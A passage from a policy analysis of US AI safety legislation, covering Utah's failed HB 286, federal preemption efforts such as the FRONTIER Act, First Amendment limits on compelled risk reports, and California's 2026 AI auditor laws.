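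Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan. Before putting a new or substantially modified model into such a chatbot, they would also have had to publish a summary of their child safety risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. Most chatbot laws lack such a duty to look for harm before release. The duty would have applied to any foundation model that a large frontier developer used in its chatbot, so the developer couldn't have avoided it by keeping the model's training compute below 10^26 operations.

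The drafting is mostly sound. SB 53 already uses a test of whether a model's conduct would be murder or theft if a human did it, and HB 286 used the same test for harm to children. HB 286 also had the same difficulty, because a company would have to decide what counts as reckless in software. Keeping the two categories separate would also suit California, because SB 53 limits cities' power to make rules about "catastrophic risk". A separate category would add a duty without taking more power from cities.

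HB 286 was still much narrower than the EU's definition. It left out discrimination, persuasion and harm to adults. It probably would not have covered a chatbot that gently drew a teenager away from friends without causing severe distress, either.

The bill died on 6 March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, had presented it as popular, and Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* put support among Utah voters at 90%. A sponsor's polling figure is weak evidence of how legislators will vote. Deseret News (2026) reported that some of the state's leading AI policy experts feared Fiefia's proposals would slow progress and conflict with the Trump administration. That conflict came in February, when Axios reported that the White House had told Utah's Senate leadership it opposed the bill.

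The narrower Illinois bill, SB 315, did far better. Crowell & Moring report that it passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously in May, and that OpenAI endorsed it.

This contrast is suggestive, but the bills differed in much more than scope. Utah has a Republican legislature, and the White House opposed HB 286. Illinois has a Democratic legislature and was following two other large states, and its bill had the support of a leading developer. The child protection plan may not be why the Utah bill failed, because the administration's December 2025 executive order exempted child safety laws from its proposal to override state rules. HB 286's provisions on catastrophic risk were at least as likely to have caused the White House's opposition. The Illinois bill passed easily even though its requirement for yearly audits made it stricter than California's law, so a demanding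 bill can pass with the right supporters.

California provides a better comparison because one legislature voted on both subjects. In 2025 it passed SB 53 and SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, as separate bills. Legislators were evidently willing to protect users from harmful conversations, but nobody has tested whether the same majority would have accepted one bill that made frontier developers assess both catastrophic harm and harm from conversations.

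Combining them would make a bill harder to pass, because each added harm brings in new opponents and gives existing ones something else to dispute. CSIS found that American states and foreign governments disagree about key definitions and scope, and that such details have often blocked legislation. Colorado also repealed its broad law on discrimination before it took effect, but that law put duties on thousands of businesses that used AI, including small ones. A duty on a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have fewer but much richer opponents.

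### The federal executive order

Even after a state law passes, federal law can displace it, which is called preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

President Trump then acted alone, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that make models change truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

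The order singled out discrimination rules as a problem. It claimed that Colorado's 2024 law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Justice Department followed up in April by joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The order did not single out catastrophic-risk rules in the same way, but a national reporting standard could displace much of what SB 53 requires.

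An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The federal government needs an act of Congress, an agency rule that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling against the state. Crowell & Moring doubts that an FCC standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress had clearly delegated the power. Even so, Moses expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement and writes that the task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

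### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress's proposals treat the two kinds of rule differently from the executive order. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave laws on AI use in place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this wording could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

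On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, called it a uniform standard "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps SB 53's thresholds and single-incident test in its definition of catastrophic risk.

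The bill is wider than SB 53 in a few places. It covers a model that gives someone help that isn't publicly available to develop a "cyber weapon", so it might cover the earlier example of a criminal who used a model to attack a power grid, even though a human directed the attack. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organization, a body with a federal licence to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

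None of this adds a slow-building harm, and one provision would make the omission matter more. The outside body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill doesn't limit which benefits count. If a chatbot saved its users millions of hours of work but made many of them lonelier, the body could count the saved time but not the loneliness. The officials who would write the detailed rules could raise the compute and spending thresholds, but the bill gives them no power to add harms.

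The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill is aimed at. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, and their laws protecting minors.

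| Federal measure | State rules on catastrophic risk | State rules on other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Not singled out, but a national reporting standard could displace them | Colorado's discrimination law named as a problem; child safety laws spared from the proposed override |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Could be displaced for three years | Laws on development displaced; laws on use kept |
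| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties barred | Laws on use and laws protecting minors kept; other duties on developers uncertain |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore displace the narrow laws and leave many of the wider ones in force. Its sponsors want to replace state duties that overlap with the federal ones, and the narrow laws overlap most. A narrow definition might help a state law survive a court challenge, but it would not protect the law from a federal bill like this one.

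The effect on a wider frontier law is harder to predict. If California required developers to publish tests of how persuasive their models are, the state could argue that the bill bars only duties about catastrophic risk, not persuasion. A developer could reply that the ban on new duties concerning audits and incident reports isn't limited to catastrophes, at least as the summary words it. The exception for laws on use wouldn't clearly help California, because it protects rules for deployers and users. A duty limited to children, like Utah's, would be safer.

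Some AI safety groups welcomed the change from the June draft. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action in the weeks after the House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

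Senators were working on a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear how many state laws the bill would override. If it overrode state laws on subjects it didn't regulate, it would eliminate a wider state duty without replacing it.

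### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

A wider law could also fail under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Requiring a company to publish a report compels speech, and the standard courts apply depends on what the company must say.

The relaxed standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech. Few laws survive that test, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve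 it.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited when the relaxed *Zauderer* standard applies. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free and low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

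Two later cases involved requirements closer to the reports that critics of SB 53 want. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided both in 2024.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. In these reports, companies had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give their opinions on politically contested questions. In February 2025, California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

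The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required something very like an assessment before release. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to report on the risk that the service would expose them to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The court found this, too, probably unconstitutional, because the state was making private companies judge which speech was harmful to children. The reports went to the state, not the public, but that didn't change the result. The court added that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

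These decisions would make it very risky to require a report on misinformation. To say how often its model spreads misinformation, a company has to decide which statements about vaccines, elections or immigration are false, and the state would be requiring it to disclose those judgments. xAI made a similar complaint in its lawsuit against Colorado.

The best reply is that a legislature can require companies to report measurements without requiring them to give opinions. Suppose each large developer had to report how many points a conversation with its model shifted people's views. The company would not have to judge whether those views were true or say what it planned to do about the shift. Unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, the number would describe the company's own product. Other laws already require drug companies to report side effects and listed companies to report losses.

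Bias in hiring falls between these cases. A company could report a factual test result, such as how often its model favoured White or Black names in otherwise identical applications. But if the law also required the company to explain how it would remove "discrimination", the company would have to take a position on what discrimination is, and the federal government's case against Colorado shows how contested that has become.

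The reply only partly solves the problem. Someone has to choose what to measure, and a state that picked abortion and gun control for its persuasion test would be accused of targeting speech about them. The state could reduce this problem by having companies draw topics at random from a long list. It's also uncertain whether the relaxed standard applies to reports that aren't part of an advertisement or a sale. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply it in both 2024 cases, and not only because of the reports' political content.

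That uncertainty affects SB 53 as well. The law compels companies to give opinions about which abilities they would treat as dangerous and why their safeguards are good enough. SB 53's narrow scope is still an advantage, because a court applying strict scrutiny would readily accept that preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but might not accept the same of preventing a small drift in political opinion.

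The First Amendment is therefore a stronger argument for the narrow definition than the difficulty of drafting or finding votes. But it is much stronger for some harms than for others. It would probably defeat a duty to report on misinformation, and it has less force against a duty to measure how often users in distress received the wrong response. A legislature could also put the wider duties in separate sections and state that the rest of the act survives if a court strikes one down, as HB 286 did. California could then keep its rules on biological weapons even if a court struck down a duty to report on persuasion.

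### California's current plans

California is revising its frontier law without changing the list of harms. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Moses explains that SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system in which the state certifies independent verification organizations. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register and meet standards for independence and reporting from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

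Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, sets deadlines for both laws. California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish its first preparations for the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The agency had until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

The order required recommendations on "at least" four measures, so the agency could have proposed new kinds of harm. One of the four would broaden the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases of lost control. The order's preamble mentions AI's effects on society and workers, but its instructions do not. The recommendations Newsom announced in November did not add discrimination, emotional dependence or persuasion to the risks that developers must assess.

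Newsom has dealt with some of those subjects separately. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) covers AI that the state buys, and N-9-26 describes that order as a protection for civil rights and privacy. A workforce order that the Governor of California (2026) published in May calls for studies and recommendations on AI and jobs. California can use its purchasing power to ask suppliers about bias, but only for products it is considering buying. The study of jobs will depend on what the state can find out for itself, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose which work their customers are automating.

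The new audit laws may still make a wider duty more practical later. According to Moses, the register will cover anyone who audits AI, which would include people who check hiring software for bias as well as people who test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Once the state has standards for auditors and a register of them, there will be less reason to wait until California can check the current reports before adding more harms.
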